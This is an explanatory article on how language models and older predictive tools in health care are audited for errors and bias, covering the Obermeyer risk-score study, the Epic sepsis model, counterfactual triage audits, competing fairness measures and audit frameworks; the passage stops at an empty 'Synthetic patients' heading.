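# Auditing and monitoring AI in health care: how language models are tested for bias and watched after deployment

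## Auditing and monitoring health AI: the basic ideas

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text in reply to a prompt, which is a question or instruction from a person or another program. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to draft notes and messages and to summarise records, and members of the public ask them about symptoms and treatments. The two main ways to check these systems are auditing and monitoring. An audit is a planned examination of a system at one point in time to answer stated questions. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with someone responsible for acting on the results.

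Auditors look for plain errors, such as a wrong dose in a summary, and for bias. A system is biased if it systematically treats groups of patients differently in ways their clinical needs do not justify. Good medicine often treats groups differently, so a chatbot is working properly when it raises the possibility of pregnancy with a young woman who has abdominal pain but not with a man. It is biased if it regularly suggests weaker pain relief for Black patients than for white patients with the same fracture.

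### What language models do in health care

One common use is the ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient. An LLM then drafts the visit note, which the clinician is supposed to check before signing. Of 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic's records software, 62% had adopted such a tool by 2025, according to the Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted*.

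LLMs also summarise records, for instance when a doctor takes over a patient with a long history. The doctor has no time to read the whole record, so an allergy missing from the summary is harder to notice than one missing from a note about a conversation the doctor took part in. A third use is drafting replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website. The fourth is giving advice, either to a clinician who wants a list of possible diagnoses or directly to a member of the public.

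In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians said they used AI to summarise charts, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to help with diagnosis. The question covered all types of AI. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found in June that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. Patients can act on a chatbot's answer without a clinician seeing it first.

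### Who examines a system, and what they can see

The company that makes a system usually validates it first, by running it on data the company has chosen and reporting how well it did. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, may then review the product before it goes on sale. Regulators rely largely on evidence the maker submits, and they review only products that the law treats as medical devices, which usually excludes software that only drafts notes.

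Almost anyone can audit a health AI system, including its maker, a hospital, a university group or a journalist. *Beyond ideals* (Liefgreen, Weinstein and colleagues, 2023) describes frameworks in which the auditor may be the system's developer or a medical practitioner who uses it. The auditor considers what errors the system could make in a given clinical task, along with their possible causes and consequences, and then tests for those errors, for example by comparing subgroups of patients. The hospital or the vendor does the monitoring because they hold the live data. They watch mainly for drift, a change over time in the patients, the records or the system that alters performance.

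What an examiner can find out depends heavily on what they have access to. The table lists the usual kinds of access. Logs are stored copies of real prompts and answers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns a prompt into an answer.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Anyone with an account | Sending test cases and comparing the answers | How real users phrase things, and what happens to them |
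| Logs | The hospital or the vendor | Finding errors in actual use and counting them | Often, whether an error harmed the patient |
| Model weights | The developer; anyone, if the developer has published them | Keeping one version fixed, rerunning it, studying its internals | How clinicians use the output |
| Patient outcomes | Hospitals, insurers and researchers working with them | Comparing the output with what happened to the patient | Why the system gave that output, unless the auditor also has the model |

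Outside researchers mostly work with prompts alone. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and found that 49 had tested proprietary models through an online interface, which normally gives researchers no access to the weights. The test input is typically a vignette, a short written patient case. In a counterfactual audit, the researcher changes only the patient's stated or implied identity and compares the model's answers. The cue is the wording that conveys this identity to the model. It can be a label such as "Black woman", a name, or a dialect.

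Two audits of older health software show how much more an auditor can learn with data on patient outcomes. Both systems were predictive tools, not LLMs. These tools take data from a patient's record or insurance claims and return a number. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

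### A risk score that predicted cost

Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

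Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

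The problem was the software's label, the correct answer or real outcome against which an output is scored. Race was not an input. The developers wanted to predict need for care, but need is hard to measure, so they trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs. Costs usually rise with illness, but Black patients face more obstacles to getting care. With the same number of chronic illnesses, their costs were $1,801 a year lower than white patients' costs, so an accurate cost forecast understated how ill they were.

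In the paper's terms, a score R is free of bias with respect to an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], meaning that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. With cost as Y, the software roughly passed, since Black patients at the median score cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. With illness as Y, it failed badly, but an auditor who had only the maker's own measure of success, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong.

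Doctors made the final decision on who entered the programme, but this reduced the bias only slightly. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. The researchers and the manufacturer reduced the bias far more by changing the label from cost to an index that combined cost and health. The manufacturer had first repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

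That repair was possible because Obermeyer and colleagues could see the software's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it was built to predict and what later happened to the patients. They note that researchers without this access can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sold hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could trigger an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. An external validation is an audit of a model's accuracy on patients whose data the developer did not use to build the model.

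The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (1,709), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

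As with the risk score, much of the gap came from the label. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when an alert is least useful. Singh thought the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, not that Epic had miscalculated. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Later work supported Singh's concern. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's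 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers an explanation for how hundreds of hospitals could use a weak alarm without noticing. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from the bedside how a model performs across a population, so someone has to collect and count the cases.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figures. False alarms remained common. The first version, running silently alongside, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site, so the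 poor figure from 2021 partly reflected Michigan's patients and procedures. Validation at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how the same software will perform at another.

### Why language models are harder to audit

The risk score and the sepsis model each took a fixed set of data fields and returned one number for one purpose, whereas LLMs take free text. A patient can describe the same chest pain in countless ways, with spelling mistakes, in a second language or with the crucial fact in the last line, and any of these might change the answer. Auditors can't try every wording, so they test a sample that may not resemble what real users write.

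Language models also produce free text, which is much harder to score than a number. A hospital eventually learns, more or less, whether a patient had sepsis, but no later event establishes whether a visit note was good. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a crucial drug. Automatic measures that count the overlap between a model's wording and a reference text are a poor substitute for clinical judgement, and Ferreira and Rosa warn that the common ones capture neither clinical correctness nor potential harm. The alternatives are human experts, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree, or an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output and whose own accuracy then needs checking. The label was the weak point in both of the older cases, and for most LLM tasks the auditor has to create one from scratch.

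The same model may draft notes in one department and answer patients' questions in another. Good results on the first task are weak evidence of good results on the second, because the typical errors and the people who can catch them are different. An audit is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says which task the model was doing.

An LLM's answers also vary by chance. The model writes an answer in small pieces. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Operators can turn this randomness down, but small numerical differences between runs on the maker's servers can still change the answer. The same prompt may produce "see a doctor today" once and "wait two days" the next time. This especially complicates counterfactual audits, which usually report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the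 answer changes when the patient's identity changes. To interpret the flip rate, the auditor also needs the instability floor, the share of repeated runs in which the answer changes although the prompt stays the same. If 8% of answers flip when a patient's race changes and 7% flip when nothing does, the audit has found very little evidence that race affects the answers.

Finally, the system changes. An auditor tests a configuration, which is a model with a particular version, prompt, settings and serving software, and a change to any part can change the answers. The sepsis model changed slowly enough for outsiders to keep up. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025, three years after its successor came out, so an audit of it was still useful to them. A hospital that reaches an LLM over the internet often has less control over changes. The maker can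 update or withdraw the model on its own schedule, and the vendor in between can rewrite the prompt without telling anyone. By the time an audit appears in a journal, the configuration it describes may no longer be available to retest.

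## What an audit can check

Emergency triage sorts patients by urgency when they arrive at a hospital. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that runs from level 1, for patients who need treatment immediately, to level 5, for cases that are not urgent. US emergency departments receive more than 150 million visits a year, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage by LLMs. Suppose a hospital buys an LLM product that reads the triage nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and recommends a level.

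If a vendor tells a hospital that its product has passed an audit, the hospital should ask whether the auditor examined the model alone, the configured product, the product as nurses use it, or the effect on patients.

### From the bare model to the patient

The bare model is the LLM as its maker supplies it, without the vendor's instructions or the hospital's data. An auditor needs only an account, a set of cases and a label for each case to test it. Most outside researchers use an API, which lets one program send prompts to another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that an API often has no fixed version.

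The labels need as much scrutiny as the model. Hospital records contain many triage levels, but these are nurses' first assessments, which *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes as prone to mistakes. Its tests therefore included Korean records that experts had later reviewed and a small set of teaching cases from the triage index's official handbook. A model that matches the nurses perfectly also reproduces any bias they have. *EQUITRIAGE* cites an analysis of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical presentations received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient appeared as female.

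Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs averaged 89% accuracy on 50 vignettes. Half of the vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so a program that always answered "go to the emergency department" would have scored 50%. The models confused routine appointments with home observation more often than they missed emergencies, so their accuracy would probably fall in a clinic where most patients have minor complaints.

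The configured product combines the language model with the vendor's prompt, the settings, any hospital guidelines the software retrieves, and sometimes several models that comment on each other's answers. The auditor needs access to the configuration the hospital will run and a record of its version. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) is an audit of this kind, because it used vignettes to test a finished consumer product.

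Good results for a model tested on its own may not carry over to the product built on it. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) examined teams of LLMs that discuss a case before choosing a triage level. The team structure with the largest gap between demographic groups varied by underlying model, so an auditor could not have predicted the gap from the structure alone. The models' discussions also contained a consistent difference between the sexes that was absent from the team's final decisions. An auditor who read only those decisions would have missed this difference, which could matter if the product shows nurses the reasoning.

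An audit of the product in use needs logs of what the nurse typed, what the system recommended and which triage level the nurse then assigned. Tests of the product alone don't show whether nurses leave out details the model needs, ignore its advice on busy nights or accept it every time. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI triage tool in use. With the tool, nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. This is good evidence about how the nurses and the tool perform together, but it does not prove that patients recovered better.

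To measure a tool's effect on patients, an audit needs data on outcomes such as deaths, intensive care admissions and return visits, and a comparison group whose nurses worked without the tool, preferably chosen at random. Such evidence is scarce. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 comparative studies of AI and remote triage. Four studies of adults gave a high combined AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration, but the reviewers concluded that a high AUC does not establish better outcomes or readiness for use. In modelled scenarios, they estimated that AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even a successful trial covers only the hospitals and the version of the tool it tested, and an average benefit can hide harm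 to a small group.

Auditors can also use outcome data without measuring an effect on patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern Medical Center, 2026) describes a study in which the centre's researchers did this. They took real emergency records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked several LLMs which patient to see first, and asked again after adding one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made the models wrongly switch to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

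This was still an audit of bare models, whose answers affected nobody's care, but the label was better than a nurse's original triage level. Outcomes are also imperfect labels. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) notes that they leave out what the nurse could see at the time. Timely treatment can also prevent the deterioration that would have shown a patient to be urgent.

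### Four measures of fairness

In any of these audits, the auditor has to decide what fair treatment would look like in the data. To keep the formulas short, suppose the triage system only decides whether to recommend urgent care. Let D = 1 if it does and D = 0 if not. Let Y = 1 if the patient needs urgent care, and let G be the patient's group, 1 or 2. Then P(D = 1 | G = 1) is the probability that the system recommends urgent care for a patient in group 1.

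Equal rates of recommendation, which statisticians call statistical or demographic parity, requires

P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2).

Statistical parity requires a system to recommend care at the same rate for each group. An auditor can check it using only the recommendations and each patient's group, without labels showing which recommendations were correct. It is a poor standard for triage when one group is sicker, because the system could meet it by sending healthy people from one group ahead of sick people from the other. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it better suited to settings such as hiring and admissions.

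Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, requires

An audit can check whether a model meets equalized odds, which requires the rate of positive predictions to be the same in two patient groups, both among patients who have the outcome being predicted and among those who don't. If D is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome and G is the patient's group, this means P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

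When y = 1, this probability is the sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients whom the system flags. When y = 0, it is the false-positive rate, the share of non-urgent patients whom the system flags. This measure comes closest to what a patient cares about, the chance that the system misses an emergency.

Published figures on triage errors often use a denominator other than the number of urgent patients. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 behavioural-health visits in which staff assigned urgency levels without an LLM. Staff set the urgency too low in 8.3% of all visits by patients who preferred English and 10.4% of all visits by patients who preferred Spanish. A group with a larger share of urgent patients would have a higher figure even if staff missed the same fraction of emergencies in both groups, so an auditor would need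 to divide the number of missed emergencies by the number of urgent patients in each group before comparing sensitivity.

Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 2).

An audit can estimate the chance that an urgent recommendation is correct. This matters most to the nurse, who has to decide how far to trust the recommendation.

Invariance to a change of identity concerns single patients. If x(1) is the description of a patient as a member of group 1 and x(2) the description of the same patient as a member of group 2, it requires

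D(x(1)) = D(x(2)).

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced a version of this idea that depends on a causal model, an explicit account of which facts about a person influence which others. A counterfactual audit checks a simpler version by editing the prompt. Much of its appeal is that auditors don't need to know the right triage level.

### Why the measures conflict

A system can't generally meet all of these standards. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.8 and its false-positive rate 0.1 in both groups, so that its error rates are equal. In group 1, 20% of patients need urgent care, and in group 2, 10% do. The proportion who need it is the prevalence. For 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

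| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need urgent care | 200 | 100 |
| Correct urgent recommendations | 160 | 80 |
| Mistaken urgent recommendations | 80 | 90 |
| All urgent recommendations | 240 | 170 |
| Predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

An urgent recommendation is right two-thirds of the time in group 1 and less than half the time in group 2. The system is equally good at recognising emergencies in both groups, but group 2 has fewer emergencies and more non-urgent patients, so false alarms make up a larger share of its urgent recommendations. The system also makes urgent recommendations for 24% of patients in group 1 and 17% in group 2.

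Chouldechova's formula connects these quantities. With p for prevalence, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The false-negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus the sensitivity. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and FNR are the same in two groups but the prevalence p differs, the false-positive rate (FPR) must differ too. To reach a PPV of 67% in group 2 with a sensitivity of 0.8, the system would need an FPR of 4.4%, less than half the rate in group 1. Better sensitivity alone would not be enough, because even if the system caught all 100 emergencies in group 2, the 90 false alarms would keep the PPV at 53%. The hospital could also equalise the figures by making the system worse for group 1, but that would not help either group.

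*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three fairness conditions can all hold only if a system predicts perfectly or the two groups being compared have the same proportion of urgent patients. The conditions apply to systems that give each patient a probability of needing urgent care. The first is that among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% in each group turn out to be urgent, and likewise for every other score. The second is that urgent patients have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-urgent patients do too. Even approximate versions of the conditions can all hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the proportions are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a triage nurse as much as to an LLM.

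Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, a tool with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates.

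A hospital cannot choose a standard on mathematical grounds alone. For triage, a gap in sensitivity seems the most serious, because a missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary early examination usually wastes time. A gap in predictive value can still cause harm later, because nurses who find that most alerts for one group are false may start to discount them all, including the correct ones. An auditor should therefore report the error rates, predictive values and prevalence for each group. With only one of these, the hospital cannot tell whether an apparent disparity comes from the system or from different rates of illness.

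### When a difference between groups is justified

A difference between groups counts as bias only if clinical need does not justify it, so the auditor has to know when a patient's group is medically relevant. Let Y be the outcome, G the patient's group, and X all the other information the system has about the patient, such as symptoms, vital signs and history. Group membership carries extra information if P(Y = 1 | X, G) differs from P(Y = 1 | X). If the two are equal, adding the group does not improve even an ideal model's predictions (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*). In that case, there is no clinical basis for giving different recommendations to patients who have the same X but belong to different groups.

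Extra information is necessary but not sufficient. Y, the outcome the model predicts, also has to measure need. The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited predicted costs well, but a real difference in costs can be unjust when the score is used to judge how ill patients are. The information also has to be strong enough to change the right decision.

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, provides a hard case. Wong gave three models the same description of a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's age and gender, with 30 runs for each combination. Across the younger patients the models sent women to the emergency room much less often than men of the same age:

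| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull that has no identified cause and mainly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour or other mass among the possibilities. This difference disappeared at age 65.

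The models relied on a real difference in how common the disease is, so listing different likely diagnoses is defensible. The difference in urgency is much harder to defend, because the models rated the symptoms as similarly severe for both sexes (7 to 9 out of 10), and a more likely explanation does not rule out a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous cause is 10% for the man and 4% for the woman, and that doctors want to examine anyone above 2% the same day. Both patients should then go to the emergency room. Different advice would be justified only if the cut-off were between 4% and 10%.

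A triage system should judge the chance of a dangerous cause against the same cut-off for every patient. Wong instead concludes that triage systems should separate urgency from the probability of each diagnosis. That goes too far if it means ignoring probabilities, because urgency depends partly on how likely the dangerous causes are.

An audit that penalises every difference in how a model treats groups would also penalise the justified ones. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should always be treated the same. Its alternative benchmark has 16,000 questions, mostly about law, religion, work and social harm. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in only half of them, so a model loses points both for ignoring real differences and for inventing false ones. A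 triage audit could copy this design by mixing cases where sex matters with cases where it should not.

Models do badly on such questions, but researchers disagree about why. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that a model may be able to recognise the difference and still default to the easier rule of treating everyone alike. If so, better instructions might fix some of the errors.

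Differences that appear to favour a disadvantaged group need as much scrutiny as those that appear to harm it. The teams in *Disparity Laundering* gave Black patients more urgent triage than other patients with the same presentation. Unnecessary urgency leads to extra tests and admissions, which carry their own risks, and takes staff away from other patients. The audit also showed that a fairness check based on accuracy would have passed these systems, so auditors should measure who gets urgent care separately from how often the system is right.

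### Identical answers, unequal errors

A system can ignore identity completely and still make more mistakes in one group. Suppose a triage system recommends urgent care if, and only if, a patient reports chest pain. If 90% of men with a heart attack report chest pain but only 60% of women do (invented figures), the system's sensitivity for heart attacks is 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women. A counterfactual audit that changes "man" to "woman" in the prompt would find no problem, because the answer stays the same. The gap arises because the rule fits men's symptoms better.

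A system can also have equal group rates and still fail on individuals. It might raise the urgency assigned to 50 women because they are women and lower it for 50 others for the same reason, leaving the overall rate unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) gives constructed examples of how easily this can happen.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies conditions under which the two kinds of measure agree. One of its examples uses laboratory results. People are more likely to be tested if they are sick or have higher socioeconomic status, so both illness and status affect who appears in the data. If status is connected with the disease only through this selection, invariance is equivalent to equal error rates. Emergency triage will often not meet that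 condition, because age and sex are connected with many diseases.

Anthis and Veitch also ask what it means to change someone's identity. A Black man who had been born white might have lived in another neighbourhood, had other jobs and seen other doctors. An auditor who replaces "Black" with "white" in a triage note changes none of that. The audit therefore tests whether the system reacts to the word, not whether it disadvantages people through facts associated with race. In the UT Southwestern results, race itself caused no consistent harmful shift, but describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department did. If that description appears more often in the records of one racial group, perhaps because its members have less access to a family doctor, that group will wait longer even though the system ignores race.

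Unequal error rates do not prove that a system is faulty. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups when prevalence or symptoms differ. To find the cause of a gap between one group and the whole population, they suggest giving more weight to patients whose symptoms are typical of that group, until the population has the same mix of symptoms. The auditor then compares the system's performance on the reweighted population with its actual performance on the group. If reweighting removes the gap, the mix of symptoms accounts for it. For a system that does not use group membership, a remaining gap suggests that the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups.

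An LLM that handles a symptom poorly, perhaps because few patients in its training data had it, could pass this comparison even if the symptom is common in group 2 and the poor handling harms patients there. If the records omit people who gave up and left the waiting room, neither the plain comparison nor the reweighted one is reliable unless the auditor can say how those people differ from the rest.

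### The three-layer scheme

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a widely applicable plan that divides auditing into three layers, with the findings from each feeding into the others.

A governance audit examines the company that makes the LLM. The auditor checks how the company manages risk, who is responsible for failures, and how it documents its training data and design choices. To do this, the auditor needs access to staff, premises and internal documents.

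A model audit examines the LLM after its initial training and before release. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its truthfulness, its robustness to unexpected prompts, and how easily someone could extract private training data from it. The auditor needs access to the model and its training data, which is far more access than most outside researchers have. Mökander and colleagues doubt that an auditor can say much about unjust discrimination from a model audit, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting.

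An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as the triage adviser. It has two parts. The functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and whether it fits what the model's maker says the model is for. The impact audit examines how the product affects its users and different groups, both before release and continuously afterwards. Mökander and colleagues think auditors can typically do an application audit if they can send inputs and read outputs.

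That is too little for health care because it leaves out the hospital's logs and the patients' later records. The impact audit groups use and effect together, although a tool can change what nurses do without improving anyone's health.

The scheme also has no governance audit of the hospital. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits of organisations that build on LLMs, but thought them impractical because there are so many such organisations. Yet hospital staff make many of the decisions that determine safety. They choose when the triage tool raises an alert, train the nurses and have the authority to switch the tool off. *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias* fills part of this gap by assigning separate responsibilities to the provider, the organisation that deploys the system and the clinician. It warns that when nobody knows who must audit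 the system or respond to its output, this can lead to defensive medicine and wasted money.

Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should carry out the audits. They discuss private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations, and note that a private auditor who depends on the developer for business may be too lenient. For medical devices, they suggest adding LLM audits to the testing regulators already require. This could cover a triage adviser that the law treats as a device, but usually not a tool that only drafts the triage note, even if a nurse relies on the draft to decide who can wait.

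## Audit frameworks, step by step

An audit framework is a written procedure for examining a system. Auditors calculate fairness measures from their results, and the framework covers the work around that calculation, from choosing the test cases to deciding whether to switch the system off.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually full procedure for auditing medical AI, adapted from a general method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for organisations auditing their own AI. Its worked example is a system that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested that system before any hospital used it (*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, 2022). *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) applies a method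 from clinical trials to software that was already sorting reports at a Canadian cancer registry.

The fracture system reads images, and the registry used models based on BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model, to sort text into categories. Neither example involved an LLM that writes text. Most of the steps also apply to such LLMs, but scoring free text takes extra work.

### Who does what

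The medical algorithmic audit has five stages. Liu and colleagues give the developer and the hospital different jobs in most of them, because the hospital usually can't change the model and the developer can't change how the hospital's staff work.

| Stage | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | States what the system is for | Checks that its own use matches, and states what it hopes to gain |
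| Mapping | Lists known weaknesses, including unpublished ones | Lists the risks of the clinical task, unusual inputs and the patient groups to examine |
| Collecting materials | Describes the training and test data | Describes the data from its own patients |
| Testing | Studies errors, compares subgroups and tries to make the system fail | Does the same, as far as its access allows |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, or changes its threshold or its intended use | Adds human checks, limits the use or withdraws the system |

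### Listing what could go wrong

Scoping starts with the intended use, which in the worked example was to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, after which the hospital would admit the patient under its orthopaedic team. The auditors then wrote down the intended impact, which included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The intended impact of the same product can differ between hospitals. A hospital that buys an LLM triage adviser to shorten queues has wasted its money if false alarms make them longer, but one that wants to catch more emergencies may accept longer queues.

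If nurses use a note-drafting tool to decide which patients can wait, the auditors should record that this differs from its intended use and test the tool for that use.

Liu and colleagues look for possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. The auditors write out the whole clinical process, including the steps before and after the AI, and work out how each step could fail and what would happen next. With a triage adviser, the model might misread "no chest pain", but failures could also happen outside the model. A nurse might forget to mention a blood-thinning drug, the vendor's software might cut off the end of a long note, or a hurried nurse might accept a wrong answer.

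The auditors then rank the risks with a risk priority number, which combines how severe a failure would be, how often it would happen and how likely staff are to catch it in time. The fracture auditors scored severity from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death) and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). They didn't score detection because staff would have had trouble catching most of the failures, so the detection scores would have been nearly identical.

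If auditors multiply the two scores, as engineers usually do, a harmless spelling mistake that occurs several times a day (1 × 4) and a fatal error that occurs twice a year (4 × 1) both score 4. Liu and colleagues warn against treating this number as a measure of safety or using it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. It only helps auditors decide what to look at first, and even the ranking is subjective, so two teams can easily produce different lists.

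The list also depends on who helps write it. Liu and colleagues suggest including developers, users and clinical experts. *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems* (2025) recommends that stakeholders also help design the measures of success. It cites a review of 519 studies of LLMs in health care, of which 95.4% measured accuracy but only 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity, and 4.6% measured anything about deployment. Patients might well have chosen other measures. Someone who speaks little English, for example, may care less about average accuracy than about whether the system correctly interprets a translated description of pain.

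### Collecting the evidence

Auditors next gather documentation, earlier test results and data for testing the system. Sometimes there is little to gather. *Stakeholder-centric participation* cites research showing that 43.4% of the AI health tools the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 2016 and 2022 had no reported clinical validation data.

Liu and colleagues think auditors can work from a datasheet, a document that describes where the training data came from and which patients it covers, without seeing the data. A model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on new patients, so testing it on the old data reveals little. If the datasheet shows few patients over 80, auditors know to test the model on that group. Poor documentation of training data is a weak point for audits of LLMs, and *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025)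 calls for the makers of both commercial and open-source models to improve it.

Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of access to a model's code and weights by sending the model new cases and reading its outputs, and they want developers to give every hospital a way to do this. This approach is reasonable for finding out whether a system fails. Finding out why it fails is harder without the weights, but a hospital that can't retrain the model has less use for that information.

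The scarcest material for an audit is usually the label, or correct answer, because hospitals don't routinely record one for every case a live system handles. Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker sources instead, such as registers of adverse events and user complaints, and stating their limits clearly. For LLMs those limits are severe, because staff can only report mistakes they notice, and omissions from a summary are easy to miss.

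### Synthetic patients

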